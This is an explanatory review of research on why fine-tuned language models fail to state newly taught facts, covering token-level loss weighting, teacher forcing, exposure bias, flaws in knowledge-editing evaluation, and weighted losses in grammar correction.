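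Heimann and Jacob did all their main runs on Qwen and Llama, using LoRA with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and repeated them with three random seeds.

### Four sets of facts

Housing-QA is based on a database of US eviction law as of January 2021. Each question, such as whether a corporate landlord must have an attorney, applies to up to 48 jurisdictions, and the right answer often differs between them. The training text is "Yes" or "No", followed by "See" and the statute's citation. The answer is one token long, and the citation averages sixteen. Over the 1,176 training examples, answers make up 5.1% of the tokens, citations 81.4% and the fixed wording 13.5%.

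These citations are largely new information to the model, unlike the unchanged tokens of the Florida amendment. Before tuning, Qwen picked the right citation from ten options 58% of the time. In Housing-QA, then, a short new fact shares the loss mainly with another new fact that is longer.

NC-Real and OpenFDA are closer to an amended law because they swap a value inside real text. NC-Real presents its altered values as the law of an invented state, New Cambria. OpenFDA has 1,358 training passages from the labels of 735 drugs, with the doses changed. RealVal is the smallest set, with 182 training texts for Qwen. It is for teaching the model true values that it got wrong.

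| Data set | Fact tokens | Share of trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Housing-QA | Yes-or-no answers about state housing law | 5.1% |
| NC-Real | Invented values in real eviction statutes | 2.2% |
| RealVal (Qwen version) | True statutory values the model had wrong | 0.89% |
| OpenFDA | Invented doses in real drug labels | 14.9% |

Three of the four come from the same database of eviction law, so they are not fully independent tests.

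### What the scores measure

For Housing-QA, the score is the within-group AUC (area under the curve). If the answer to a question is yes in 10 of the trained jurisdictions and no in 15, there are 150 pairs of one yes-jurisdiction and one no-jurisdiction. The AUC is the fraction of these pairs in which the model gives "Yes" a higher probability for the yes-jurisdiction. Heimann and Jacob calculate it for each of 99 questions and average the results. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A model that only becomes more likely to answer "Yes" everywhere doesn't score higher, because the AUC depends only on the order of the jurisdictions.

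NC-Real and OpenFDA use the overwrite rate, which compares the average log-probability per token of the new value with that of the original. A model equally likely to score either value higher would have a rate of about 0.5, so one that has learned the original text well starts far lower.

Both scores rank answers that the test supplies and do not measure what the model writes by itself.

### Uniform against balanced training

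For OpenFDA, the comparison below is with uniform training plus a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. The penalty probably matters little for this comparison. On NC-Real it lowered Qwen's overwrite rate only from .909 to .896, and on OpenFDA the new doses had the same average log-probability in Qwen with and without it.

| Data set and score | Model | Untuned | Uniform | Balanced |
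|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing-QA, AUC | Qwen | .560 | .652 | .760 to .769 |
| NC-Real, overwrite rate | Qwen | .133 | .909 | .954 |
| OpenFDA, overwrite rate | Qwen | .083 | .544 (with penalty) | .788 to .799 |
| OpenFDA, overwrite rate | Llama | .065 | .604 (with penalty) | .842 to .852 |

On Housing-QA, uniform training closes about a fifth of the gap between the untuned score and a perfect one, and balanced training closes nearly half, so even the balanced model is far from knowing all the answers it trained on. For the 23 jurisdictions absent from training, the AUC rose much less, from .541 to .576 with uniform training and to about .60 with balanced training. Most of the gain therefore comes from learning particular states' laws rather than from getting better at housing questions in general.

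By this measure, uniform training mostly works on NC-Real. The model prefers the new value in nine cases out of ten, although that value holds only 2.2% of the loss weight. Balancing reduces the remaining errors from 9.1% to 4.6%. The two methods are also close in Llama's probabilities. After uniform training, the new values had an average log-probability of −0.61 per token and the original ones −5.01, a difference of 4.40. After balanced training, the difference was 4.51 or 4.59, depending on the version.

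The RealVal score is how often the model ranks the true value above its six alternatives, and the untuned model starts at zero. On Qwen, balanced training with equal group shares reached .969, ahead of uniform training. Some of this improvement can come from getting better at guessing legal numbers in general, without learning any particular fact. Heimann and Jacob estimated that part by scoring the model on statutes it had not trained on, then subtracted it. On Qwen, balanced training's lead came mainly from the facts the model had been taught. On Llama, the two methods were about level after the subtraction, and uniform training scored lower overall because the model guessed less well on the untrained statutes.

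Uniform training does much worse on OpenFDA than on NC-Real, even though the fact tokens' share of the loss is nearly seven times as large in OpenFDA. The loss share alone therefore does not decide whether a model learns a fact. The strength of the model's initial bias toward the original values does not explain the gap either, because the untuned Qwen model favored them by a similar margin in both sets (2.34 in log-probability per token in NC-Real and about 2.0 in OpenFDA).

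Repetition is a more likely explanation. In NC-Real, the model sees each altered value twelve times. OpenFDA has about as many training passages as altered doses, so the model probably sees each dose about three times. OpenFDA also has several times as many facts to learn, and the same doses recur across many drugs. Raising the fact tokens' share of the loss helps within a single data set, but comparing shares between data sets is a poor way to predict how well uniform training will work.

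### Changing the share step by step

Comparing two methods doesn't settle whether the loss share causes the difference between them, so Heimann and Jacob trained Qwen on Housing-QA with nine weightings. The citations' share of the loss ranged from about a third or less to 81%, its share under uniform training. The AUC fell almost steadily as the citations' share rose, with a correlation of −0.945. A straight line through the nine results had a typical error of 0.011, about the same as the variation between seeds.

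The AUC for the untrained jurisdictions stayed between .576 and .62 throughout. Changing the weights therefore affected how well the model learned the taught answers but had little effect on its general ability with such questions.

In another check, Heimann and Jacob changed the groups instead of the weighting rule, splitting each citation into two parts and giving each part its own group. All four groups had equal shares of the loss, so the citations' share rose from a third to half, and the AUC fell from .772 to .754. A drop was expected from the earlier results, though this one is not much larger than the variation between seeds.

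These experiments show that the weighting matters, but they do not isolate the effect of the citations' share of the loss. In the main series, the answers' share fell from 33% to 5% as the citations' share rose from 33% to 81%. A model may do worse because the citations interfere with the answers or because the answers receive too little weight, and the correlation would be the same either way.

The benefit also levels off. When Heimann and Jacob computed the loss on the answers alone (a share of 100%), the AUC was .768, no better than with a share of about a third. On this data set, raising the share from 5% to a third brings nearly all of the gain.

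### Model size, LoRA rank and new wording

The advantage of balancing grew with model size. On Housing-QA, the equal-shares version had no advantage over uniform training for the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its advantage was 0.025 at 4 billion parameters and 0.108 at 9 billion. Heimann and Jacob also tested a 27-billion-parameter model, which was available only in a version already trained to follow instructions. They compared it with the 9-billion-parameter model of the same type, and the larger model again benefited more.

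This pattern makes it unlikely that uniform training fails simply because small models lack room for the facts, since balancing should then help small models most and large ones least. But two features of the experiment may exaggerate the trend. Heimann and Jacob chose the questions by testing which ones the 9-billion-parameter model was unsure about, so the set suits that model better than the others. They also trained all sizes at the same learning rate. Small models often need a higher one, so the smallest may have learned too little under either method for a difference to appear.

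Heimann and Jacob varied the rank of the LoRA matrices on Housing-QA and found that balancing helped at every rank they tried. The rank limits how much fine-tuning can change the model, so if uniform training did badly because the citations used up this limited capacity, a higher rank should have closed the gap between the two methods. Instead, the size of the advantage went up and down with no steady trend. Very high ranks sometimes made both methods worse, which Heimann and Jacob attribute to overfitting.

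They also checked whether the model had only learned to respond to the exact wording of the test questions. They reworded 126 questions, keeping about a third of the important words on average. The AUC fell from .658 to .592 with uniform training and from .764 to .698 with balanced training. Both drops were .066, so the advantage of balancing stayed at .106.

### Does balanced training only take bigger steps?

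Reweighting the tokens also changes the length of the gradient. At the start of training on Housing-QA, the gradient was 2.6 times as long in the equal-shares version as in uniform training. If this makes every step 2.6 times as large, balanced training might perform better only because it changes the model more.

Research on LoRA gives good reason to take this objection seriously. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 studies that proposed or tested improvements to LoRA and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. It then compared nine of the improved methods with ordinary LoRA, tuning the learning rate for each. The best scores of all ten methods were within 1 to 2% of each other, although some of the original papers had reported gains of more than 35%. These methods change LoRA itself and not the token weights, so the result does not carry over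 directly, but it does show how easily a shared learning rate can produce a false advantage.

Heimann and Jacob addressed the objection in two ways. In one experiment, they trained each method at several learning rates and compared the best results. Balanced (equal-shares) training did best at the original rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Uniform training did best at 5 × 10⁻⁵, where its AUC rose from 0.652 to 0.685. They report that the advantage of balanced training fell from 0.108 before tuning to 0.090 after.

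Heimann and Jacob write that tuning removes roughly 30% of the advantage, but a fall from 0.108 to 0.090 is a loss of 16%. The 30% figure fits if the advantage after tuning is 0.075, which is the balanced score in their main results (0.760) minus 0.685. The true advantage after tuning is therefore probably between 0.075 and 0.090, which is still most of the original advantage.

The best learning rate for uniform training is 2.5 times the original one, almost the same factor by which the gradient lengths differ. At that rate, uniform training takes steps about as large as balanced training was suspected of taking. If step size explained the whole difference, uniform training should have reached about .76, but it reached .685.

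But all the runs lasted three epochs, so tuning the learning rate does not show whether uniform training would catch up if it ran longer. The best rate for uniform training may also lie between the few rates that Heimann and Jacob tried.

In the other experiment, they tried to make the first steps equally large by dividing the learning rate of balanced training by 2.6, to 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, and leaving uniform training at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The advantage fell to 0.027 for the equal-shares version and 0.035 for the other version. Three quarters of the original difference disappeared, but the rest was still larger than the variation between seeds.

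The meaning of this second result depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, a gradient 2.6 times as long produces a step 2.6 times as large, and the lower learning rate corrects for it. Adam largely cancels the length of the gradient, so the steps would already have been about equal, and dividing the learning rate would have made the steps of balanced training 2.6 times too small. Heimann and Jacob do not name their optimizer, but plain gradient descent at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would barely change a LoRA model in a run this short, so they very probably used Adam or something similar. If so, the test put balanced training at a disadvantage, and 0.027 is a low estimate of its benefit.

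One way to compare the four settings is to work out how strongly each trains the two kinds of token. Balancing gives an answer token 6.5 times its uniform weight and a citation token 0.41 times. Multiplying these weights by the learning rate gives each kind of token's effective rate under plain gradient descent. For Adam, a rough estimate for the start of training also divides by the 2.6. The table shows rates relative to uniform training at the original learning rate, which is set to 1.

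| Setting | AUC | Answers / citations, plain gradient descent | Answers / citations, Adam (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | .652 to .655 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Uniform, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | .685 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Balanced, 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | .682 | 2.5 / 0.16 | 1.0 / 0.06 |
| Balanced, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | .760 | 6.5 / 0.41 | 2.5 / 0.16 |

If the optimizer was plain gradient descent, the two middle rows train the answers equally strongly and the citations very differently, yet their scores are almost the same. This would mean that the citations don't interfere with the answers. Balancing would help because it raises the effective learning rate for the answers alone, whereas a higher learning rate raises it for every token. Raising it for every token eventually hurts, since all the methods did worse at 1 × 10⁻⁴ than at their best rates.

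If the optimizer was Adam, the rows pair up differently. Uniform training at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and balanced training at 2 × 10⁻⁵ train the answers equally strongly, but the score is .075 higher when the citations receive less weight. The other two rows also train the answers equally strongly, and the one with less weight on the citations scores about .027 higher. This suggests that the citations interfere with learning the answers. Adam is the more likely optimizer, so this reading is more plausible, but it rests on four settings of one model on one data set.

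The lower learning rate also had a benefit. Heimann and Jacob tested whether the models could still pick the right citation for jurisdictions absent from training. The untuned model did so 75% of the time. This fell to 58% after uniform training and 60% after balanced training at the original rate, but only to 67% after balanced training at the lower rate. The smaller drop may not be due to balancing, because *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a smaller learning rate can by itself greatly reduce the loss of general ability in fine-tuning on a specialised field. Separating the two effects would require testing uniform training at the lower rate too.

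All the experiments on step size, model size, LoRA rank and the gradual change of weights used Housing-QA, the data set that least resembles an amended text. NC-Real has no comparison with separately tuned learning rates, and the difference there is only 0.045, so a better rate for uniform training might remove much of it. The gap of about 0.25 on OpenFDA would be harder to close this way, but nobody has tested this.

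### Independent evidence

Heimann and Jacob work at Ivo, a company that sells AI tools for reviewing contracts. Jung (2026) describes its customers as companies' in-house legal teams in *Ivo Raises $55M to Bring AI Contract Intelligence to Every In-House Legal*. Ivo therefore has a commercial interest in better ways to train models on legal text. That is no reason to dismiss the results, and Heimann and Jacob include their code and two new data sets, NC-Real and OpenFDA, with the paper. But the paper is dated 24 November 2026, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiments yet.

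The closest earlier evidence that Heimann and Jacob know of is a 2023 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, who trained models to produce an explanation together with the answer. When both were in a single text with uniform loss weights, the models could do worse than models trained on the answer alone. Heimann and Jacob conclude that the explanation took loss weight away from the answer. Another possible reason is that, if the model has to write the explanation first, a mistake in it can lead to a wrong answer, whatever the weights were in training.

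*Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure but gives a different cause. Models that have learned whole passages of new facts can often reproduce a passage but cannot answer questions about its individual facts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the earlier sentences, which make later facts easier to predict during training than in a separate question. They altered the model's information about the positions of earlier sentences while it learned each new one, and recall of single facts improved with five editing methods and two models. In the three methods that train the model's weights directly on the passage, each sentence still counted toward the loss in proportion to its length, so recall improved without any change in the loss shares. The other two methods also gained a stage that learns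 each sentence separately, which may explain part of their improvement.

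## How can the loss be low when the model still does not state the fact?

Suppose a model has nearly memorised the amended Florida paragraph. It gives each of the 98 unchanged tokens a probability of 0.999, but it gives "3" only 0.05. Once "3" is in the text, it gives "0" a probability of 0.99. The average loss is 0.031, which would look excellent in a training log. If the model writes the paragraph by sampling from these probabilities, it still gets the first digit wrong 19 times out of 20.

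The average loss over 100 tokens can be low even if the model predicts one of them badly. The average over the fact tokens alone can also be low despite a bad prediction, because teacher forcing supplies the correct text before each prediction, and that text may contain part of the fact.

### How the supplied text gives the fact away

The training program scores the model's prediction of "0" with the "3" before it already in the text. Thirty days is a common notice period, so a model that has learned nothing about the amendment can still guess the "0".

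Now suppose the paragraph mentions the period again, in a phrase such as "the 30-day notice". The model can copy the number from the first mention, which is in the supplied text, so it might give the second "3" a probability of 0.98 and its "0" a probability of 0.99. The four fact tokens then have an average log-probability of −0.76, the same as if each had a probability of 0.47. The model's top prediction is right for three of the four, but only the first "3" tests whether the weights contain the new law.

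Copying also affects what the model learns. The three easy tokens have a combined pull of 0.04, compared with 0.95 for the first "3". Repeating a fact within one text therefore increases its share of the loss but does little to make the model store it. Repeating it in separate texts works better because each text has its own first mention.

In free generation, the model has to pick the first digit itself. If it picks "1", "5" is almost certain to follow, and the later mention will probably copy "15". The result is a fluent statement of the old law. Nothing later contradicts the wrong number, so the model has no cue to correct it.

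*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task in which this kind of leakage makes the model fail completely. Several paths lead outward from a central point of a graph. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's connections and a goal at the end of one path, and must write the path from the centre to that goal. Every point after the first is easy under teacher forcing, because the model only has to look up which connection starts at the point just supplied. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

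The first step is the hard one because it requires tracing the path back from the goal. Models that fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly did no better than guessing on new graphs of the same shape. With five paths, they were right about one time in five. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had models write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch solved the task.

The comparison with facts is limited because a model has to work out the first step of a new graph, but only has to memorise the first digit of a statute. Teacher forcing does not prevent memorising. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment on the same task in which first-step accuracy stayed at chance for new graphs but kept improving for the training graphs.

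*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) attributes the failure to an "insufficient gradient signal" on the early token. The gradient on that token's own logit stays close to 1 in size as long as the model gives the token a low probability. But the cheat lets the model predict the later tokens without solving the problem, so they no longer help it learn the early one.

### Exposure bias and the dispute over its size

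Exposure bias is the mismatch between the preceding text a model gets in training and the preceding text it gets in use. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Bengio and colleagues (2015), who proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling, and to Ranzato and colleagues (2016). According to *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022), Ranzato and colleagues suggested that the mismatch might make errors accumulate.

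To make this exact, let $\ell(c)$ measure how far the model's next-token probabilities after a text $c$ are from those of an ideal writer. Over $T$ tokens, the two quantities to compare are

$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{c \sim d_t^{\text{data}}}[\ell(c)], \qquad L_{\text{use}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{c \sim d_t^{\text{model}}}[\ell(c)]$$

In the first sum, the preceding texts come from the training data, and in the second the model has written them. Minimising the usual loss reduces $L_{\text{train}}$. Arora and colleagues borrow a bound on $L_{\text{use}}$ from research on imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert:

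$$T\epsilon \le L_{\text{use}} \le T^2\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average error per token on correct text. The lower end applies when mistakes have no effect on later tokens, and the upper end applies when one mistake makes every later token wrong.

When $T = 1$, the two ends are the same. Exposure bias cannot affect the first token of an answer, because only the prompt comes before it.

Exposure bias concerns what the model writes after its first error. The training loss already accounts for the first error, because the probability of sampling a particular text exactly is the product of its teacher-forced probabilities. People often illustrate exposure bias by calculating that a model that errs on 1% of tokens has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. But this calculation uses only error rates on correct text, so it doesn't measure what happens after an error.

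He and colleagues doubted that exposure bias does much harm. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages of either real text or text it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been clearly better, and increasingly so after longer passages. But when they compared the two kinds of continuation, the ratios of their quality scores and of their diversity scores were between 0.998 and 1.008 for preceding texts of 20 to 60 words, where 1 means no difference. The model even produced reasonable sentences after text with shuffled words, an ability they call self-recovery.

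These scores are a poor measure of factual accuracy because they mostly compare short word sequences with those in real articles. Changing 30 days to 15 in a paragraph would barely change its score. In a sample about the air force officer Frank Headlam, the model wrote that he flew "both jet aircraft and Mitsubishi A6M Zero fighters". The sentence is fluent, but no score in the study tests whether it is true, so a model can recover its style after an error without correcting the error.

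Arora and colleagues found a much larger effect with GPT-2, over continuations of up to 512 tokens. They used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for the ideal writer and measured the model's departure from it at each token. The accumulated error grew almost as the square of the length. It was 61% higher than the per-token error alone would produce when the model always took the most probable token, and 39% higher with sampling.

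The sampling figure is the better estimate of exposure bias, because always taking the top token makes models repeat themselves, which adds errors of its own. The two studies may also be compatible, since one compared the general quality of short continuations and the other added up small departures over long ones. Both used models that are tiny by current standards, and neither tested whether a model states a newly taught fact.

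### A weak signal and a changed context

Gradient dominance concerns how the training signal divides among tokens, and exposure bias concerns which text precedes them. Either can occur without the other.

In Housing-QA, the signal is weak even though there is no exposure bias. The answer, "Yes" or "No", is the first token of the response, so the model generates nothing before it that could cause an error. The model still learned these answers much less well with uniform training than with balanced training.

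In the reverse case, training puts all of the loss weight on the two new digits, until the model predicts "30" with near certainty after the exact words of the statute. A user then asks about notice periods, and the model begins its answer in its own words: "Either party can end the tenancy by giving". If that wording is still more strongly associated with the old law, the model may continue with "15". This can happen even though all of the training signal came from those digits, because the model learned the fact in a context that it does not produce itself.

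The two problems compound when they occur together. A weak signal leaves the first "3" at a low probability, so the model usually starts with the wrong digit, which makes the rest of the old value likely. Giving the fact tokens more weight can reduce both effects, because a model that starts with the right digit is then continuing from text it saw in training.

Weights cannot do more than that about exposure bias, because every term in the weighted loss still contains the correct preceding text $y_{<t}$, whatever the value of $m_t$. Shen and colleagues list gradient starvation and exposure bias as separate flaws of fine-tuning and recommend token-level priorities for both. Their example for exposure bias is a form of scheduled sampling, which changes the preceding text and not just the weights.

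### Ranking a value and writing it

After uniform training on NC-Real, the statutes with altered values, Qwen usually ranked the new value above the original but rarely wrote it when it always took the most probable next token. Heimann and Jacob ran the same two tests on the untuned model and after balanced training:

| Result on NC-Real | Untuned | Uniform | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the new value above the original | .133 | .909 | .954 |
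| Writes the new value | .000 | .047 | .190 to .196 |
| Writes the original value | .114 | .095 | .042 to .046 |
| Writes neither | .886 | .859 | .766 |

Balancing improves the ranking only modestly. In free generation, the model states the new value about four times as often with balancing, but still in fewer than one case in five. After uniform training, the model still writes the old value twice as often as the new one.

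This gap exists even before fine-tuning. The untuned model ranks the original value above the altered one in 87% of cases but writes the original value in only 11%. Exposure bias explains little of the gap, because both tests supply the same correct text before the value.

One reason is that free generation allows many alternatives to the new value, including wordings that postpone the number or leave it out, such as "the period stated in the lease". When the balanced model did write the new value, it nearly always did so immediately. It began 17% to 18% of all continuations this way.

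Another reason is that the ranking test averages the log-probability over the tokens of each value. Suppose the original value is a single token with a probability of 0.2, and the new value has three tokens with probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9. The average log-probability is −1.61 for the original and −1.07 for the new value, so the new value ranks first. But its first token is only a quarter as probable as the original, so a model that always picks the most probable token will never write the new value.

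The NC-Real figures fit this explanation reasonably well. After balanced training by runs, Qwen gives the new values an average log-probability of −0.43 per token, or a probability of 0.65. The training texts contain about 3.4 value tokens each. If each text has one value, the typical probability of a whole value is $e^{-0.43 \times 3.4}$, or about 0.23. If the later tokens are easy to predict once the first is written, nearly all of the uncertainty is in the first token. Such a model would rank the new value first almost every time but write it in only a minority of cases.

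Always taking the top token also exaggerates the failure. If the right first token has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.45, the model never writes the right one, although sampling would produce it 40% of the time. The facts may therefore still be present in the other 80% of Heimann and Jacob's cases. Still, their result means that a ranking score of .954 is a poor guide to how often a user would see the new value.

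### Teacher-forced tests of edited models

Research on knowledge editing has relied heavily on tests of this kind. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes how the tester appends the reference answer to the question, runs the model once and records its prediction at every position of the answer. This is fast, but a model that gets the first word of a name wrong is still given the correct first word before it predicts the second. If the score is the fraction of matching tokens, a model that would answer "15" can score half when the correct answer is "30", by predicting the "0" after being given the "3".

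Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such tests overstate the success of editing methods. They assembled 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and used six methods to correct answers that a model had got wrong. Earlier tests had reported a success rate of about 96% for such methods. The average success rate was 38.5% when Llama 2 had to answer freely and another model judged the answers.

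Teacher forcing accounts for only part of that fall. In separate experiments on Llama 3, Yang and colleagues tested five of the methods, changing one feature of the test at a time. When editing and testing used the same bare question, switching from supplied text to free generation lowered the average score from .971 to .931, though one of the five, a fine-tuning method, scored 1.000 both times. When they put an instruction before the question, the same switch lowered the average from .805 to .613. Leakage therefore matters most when the test prompt differs from the training prompt, because the model is then less sure of the first token.

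The older tests also cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer, a flaw that could matter even more. When Yang and colleagues let the models stop on their own, the average fell from .906 to .298 with the bare question and from .545 to .344 with the instruction. Many models gave the right answer and then kept writing. One answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name, and another added a false statement to a correct date. These models could state the fact, so they need a different remedy than models with a weak training signal. For instance, if the training text ends with the answer and has no end marker, the loss doesn't train the model to stop there.

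Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a different setting. In *Edits Without Abilities*, they had Claude Opus 5.5 improve a small model that reads images and text by changing its weights directly, without gradient descent. In most runs, Claude built a simulator that calculated exactly how an edit to the last layer would change the next token but could not predict what would happen after the first changed token. On Arabic handwriting, an edit that helped under teacher forcing lowered the score in free generation by 0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This drop is small, and the edits mostly changed formatting, not facts.

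Hennara and colleagues also report that in five of the six tasks, suppressing a wrong token raised the probability of another wrong token. Likewise, lowering the probability of "15" in the Florida paragraph could raise that of "7" or "60" instead of the new value, "30". This would still look like progress in a test that compares only the old and new values.

Some researchers have since changed how they evaluate edited models. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure, on the grounds that teacher forcing overestimates what an edited model can write.

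### Facts that come late in a document

Even without any wrong token, a question can give the model much less helpful context than the training document did. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on summaries of 2,385 films from 2023, together with questions and answers about some of them. They then asked the models about the other films, whose summaries were also in the training data.

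The models memorised the summaries almost perfectly. Their perplexity on the summaries, which is the exponential of the average loss and has a minimum of 1, was almost 1.00. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 40.9% of questions about first sentences and between 6.3% and 11.7% of questions about later ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65.3% and between 22.5% and 27.8%.

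Later sentences may contain harder facts, so Saito and colleagues also moved the same sentence to different positions and trained a new model for each. Accuracy fell when the sentence came later. They then measured the perplexity of that sentence without the sentences that had preceded it in training. Models trained with the sentence in a later position predicted it worse, which suggests that these models had learned to produce it from the earlier sentences. Doubling the length of training helped mainly with facts near the beginning.

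This is the clearest case of a model reaching a very low loss without learning the fact in a usable form. It differs from exposure bias in the strict sense, because the models had made no error before the answer. It also differs from the problem of a fact contributing only a small share of the loss, because moving a sentence doesn't change its number of tokens. An amended number in the fortieth sentence of a statute could have all three problems.

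### Training on imperfect text

Scheduled sampling is meant to close the gap between training and use. At each position, the training program randomly supplies either the correct token or one the model has predicted. It supplies correct tokens almost everywhere at first, then gradually uses more of the model's predictions.

For the Florida amendment, the effect of scheduled sampling depends on the position. The wording before the first "3" is boilerplate that the model mostly predicts correctly, so the method hardly changes the supplied text or the pressure to learn the "3". At the next position, it can do harm. If the model has predicted "1" and the program supplies it, the target is still "0", so training teaches the model to write "10 days", which is in neither version of the law. At a later mention of the period, the method may help. If the supplied text now says "15" and the target is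 "30", copying fails and the model has to rely on its weights, but this also trains it to contradict itself within a paragraph.

Saito and colleagues tested a simpler, related method in which they replaced some of the supplied tokens with random ones and left the targets unchanged. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct answers rose from 40.9% to 60.1% for first sentences and from 14.9% to 30.4% on average over all positions. The random tokens do not imitate the model's own mistakes, so the gain probably comes from making recall less dependent on the exact context. This is promising for a fact deep inside a statute, although the study used new facts about films, which had no old values to replace.

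Bachmann and Nagarajan went further and replaced all of the supplied answer with a meaningless placeholder, so the models could no longer use it as a shortcut. The models then learned to find the path on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs they could not fit even the training data.

Another approach is to let the model write whole answers and train on those, but a person or program then has to supply the correct target. If the model has already written "15 days", an unchanged copy of the statute is no longer a sensible continuation. A person can correct the number, but then, as in the edited-answer case, the loss is again computed over the two digits and the rest of the answer together.

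Reinforcement learning avoids that by rewarding answers that state the new value, but the model has to produce one first. If "3" has a probability of 0.01, there is a 15% chance that at least one of sixteen samples contains it. At a probability of 0.3, the chance is 99.7%. Training on the model's own answers is therefore better for making a half-learned fact reliable than for introducing a new one. The exception is when the new law is in the prompt while the model writes, as in some forms of self-distillation.

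## What happens when the changed words are marked and given more weight?

Suppose someone has marked the new digits in the Florida paragraph. The simplest way to use the marks is to multiply the loss on those two tokens by some factor. Researchers in automatic grammar correction tried this in 2017 because most words in a learner's sentence are already right, so their models could reach a low loss by copying the sentence and correcting little.

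### Grammar correction as translation

Guha (2017), in *Effective Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Machine Translation Techniques*, trained models to translate faulty English into correct English. Three such models, trained with the usual loss on 2.2 million sentences, fixed only about 14% of the errors in CoNLL-2014, a standard test set, and left the mistakes in many sentences unchanged.

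Guha then changed the loss. A program aligns each learner's sentence with its correction and marks every word in the correction that replaces or adds something. During training, the loss on a marked word counts $\Lambda$ times, so the token weights $m_t$ in the weighted loss are

$$m_t = \begin{cases} \Lambda & \text{if } y_t \text{ is an edit} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one training pair, the learner wrote "there are very limited spaces" and the correction has "there is very limited space". The program marks "is" and "space".

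Deletions get no extra weight, because a deleted word leaves no token in the target. Marking the changed words would therefore add no weight to an amendment that only strikes out "not". To add weight, someone would have to mark the first word after the deletion.

Edits made up 22.32% of the target tokens in Guha's training data, so from the start they had a much larger share of the loss than the two digits in the Florida paragraph did. In the table, precision is the percentage of the model's changes that were right, and recall is the percentage of errors it fixed.

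| Edit weight $\Lambda$ | Edits' loss share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.05 | 2.48 |
| 1 | 22% | 34.48 | 14.37 |
| 2 | 36% | 37.91 | 18.69 |
| 4 | 53% | 39.84 | 22.94 |
| 6 | 63% | 40.44 | 28.57 |

Recall doubled between weights 1 and 6, and precision rose too. Guha trained only one model per weight, but the three baseline models differed by less than one point in recall, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Guha tried no weight above 6, and a higher one might have worked better.

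Extra weight can raise recall in two ways. The model may learn the corrections better, or it may just become readier to make changes. Suppose that, judging from the sentence, there is a probability $q$ of 0.3 that a word needs a particular correction. With uniform weights, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correction a probability of 0.3, so it copies the original word. With edit weight $\Lambda$, the loss is lowest at

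$$p = \frac{\Lambda q}{\Lambda q + 1 - q}$$

which is 0.72 for a weight of 6. The model then makes the change even though it is probably unnecessary. This effect alone should have lowered precision, so the rise in precision suggests that Guha's models also learned the corrections better.

The bias does not arise when a model memorises a single new fact, because the amended paragraph always has "3" in the same place. This makes $q$ equal to 1, so the formula gives $p = 1$ for any positive weight. But if the training set has two copies of the old law for each copy of the new one, a weight of 4 on the new digits raises the optimal probability for "3" from one third to two thirds.

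*Approaching Neural Grammatical Error Correction as a Low-Resource Machine Translation Task* (2018), by Junczys-Dowmunt, Grundkiewicz, Guha and colleagues, brought the weighted loss to a wider audience. *CUNI System for the Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task* (2019) describes the loss as a way to keep training from settling in a local optimum where the model copies its input. The 2018 system beat the best non-neural systems by more than 2% on the CoNLL-2014 test set and by 4% on JFLEG. Those figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the edit weights contributed.

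### Revision models that leave errors in place

Copying is still a problem in newer models. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama models to correct factual errors in summaries. In the simplest version, the model received a document and its summary and wrote a corrected summary. The Llama 3 model changed only 20% of the summaries and the Llama 2 model only 5%, although about 43% of the summaries in one of the two test sets contained an error.

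These numbers don't show that the unchanged words outweighed the corrections in the loss, because the models were also trained to copy whole texts. Half of the training summaries were already correct, and their targets were exact copies.

Another version in the same study, which Wadhwa and colleagues trained only on faulty summaries, provides better evidence. A separate program selected which test summaries to correct. The study's counts of unchanged summaries imply that the Llama 3 model left about half of the selected summaries unchanged in one test set and about four fifths in the other, where the summaries are more than four times as long. We would expect this if unchanged words dominate the training, though errors may also be harder to find in a long summary. When another model first described the error and suggested a fix, nearly all of the selected summaries changed.

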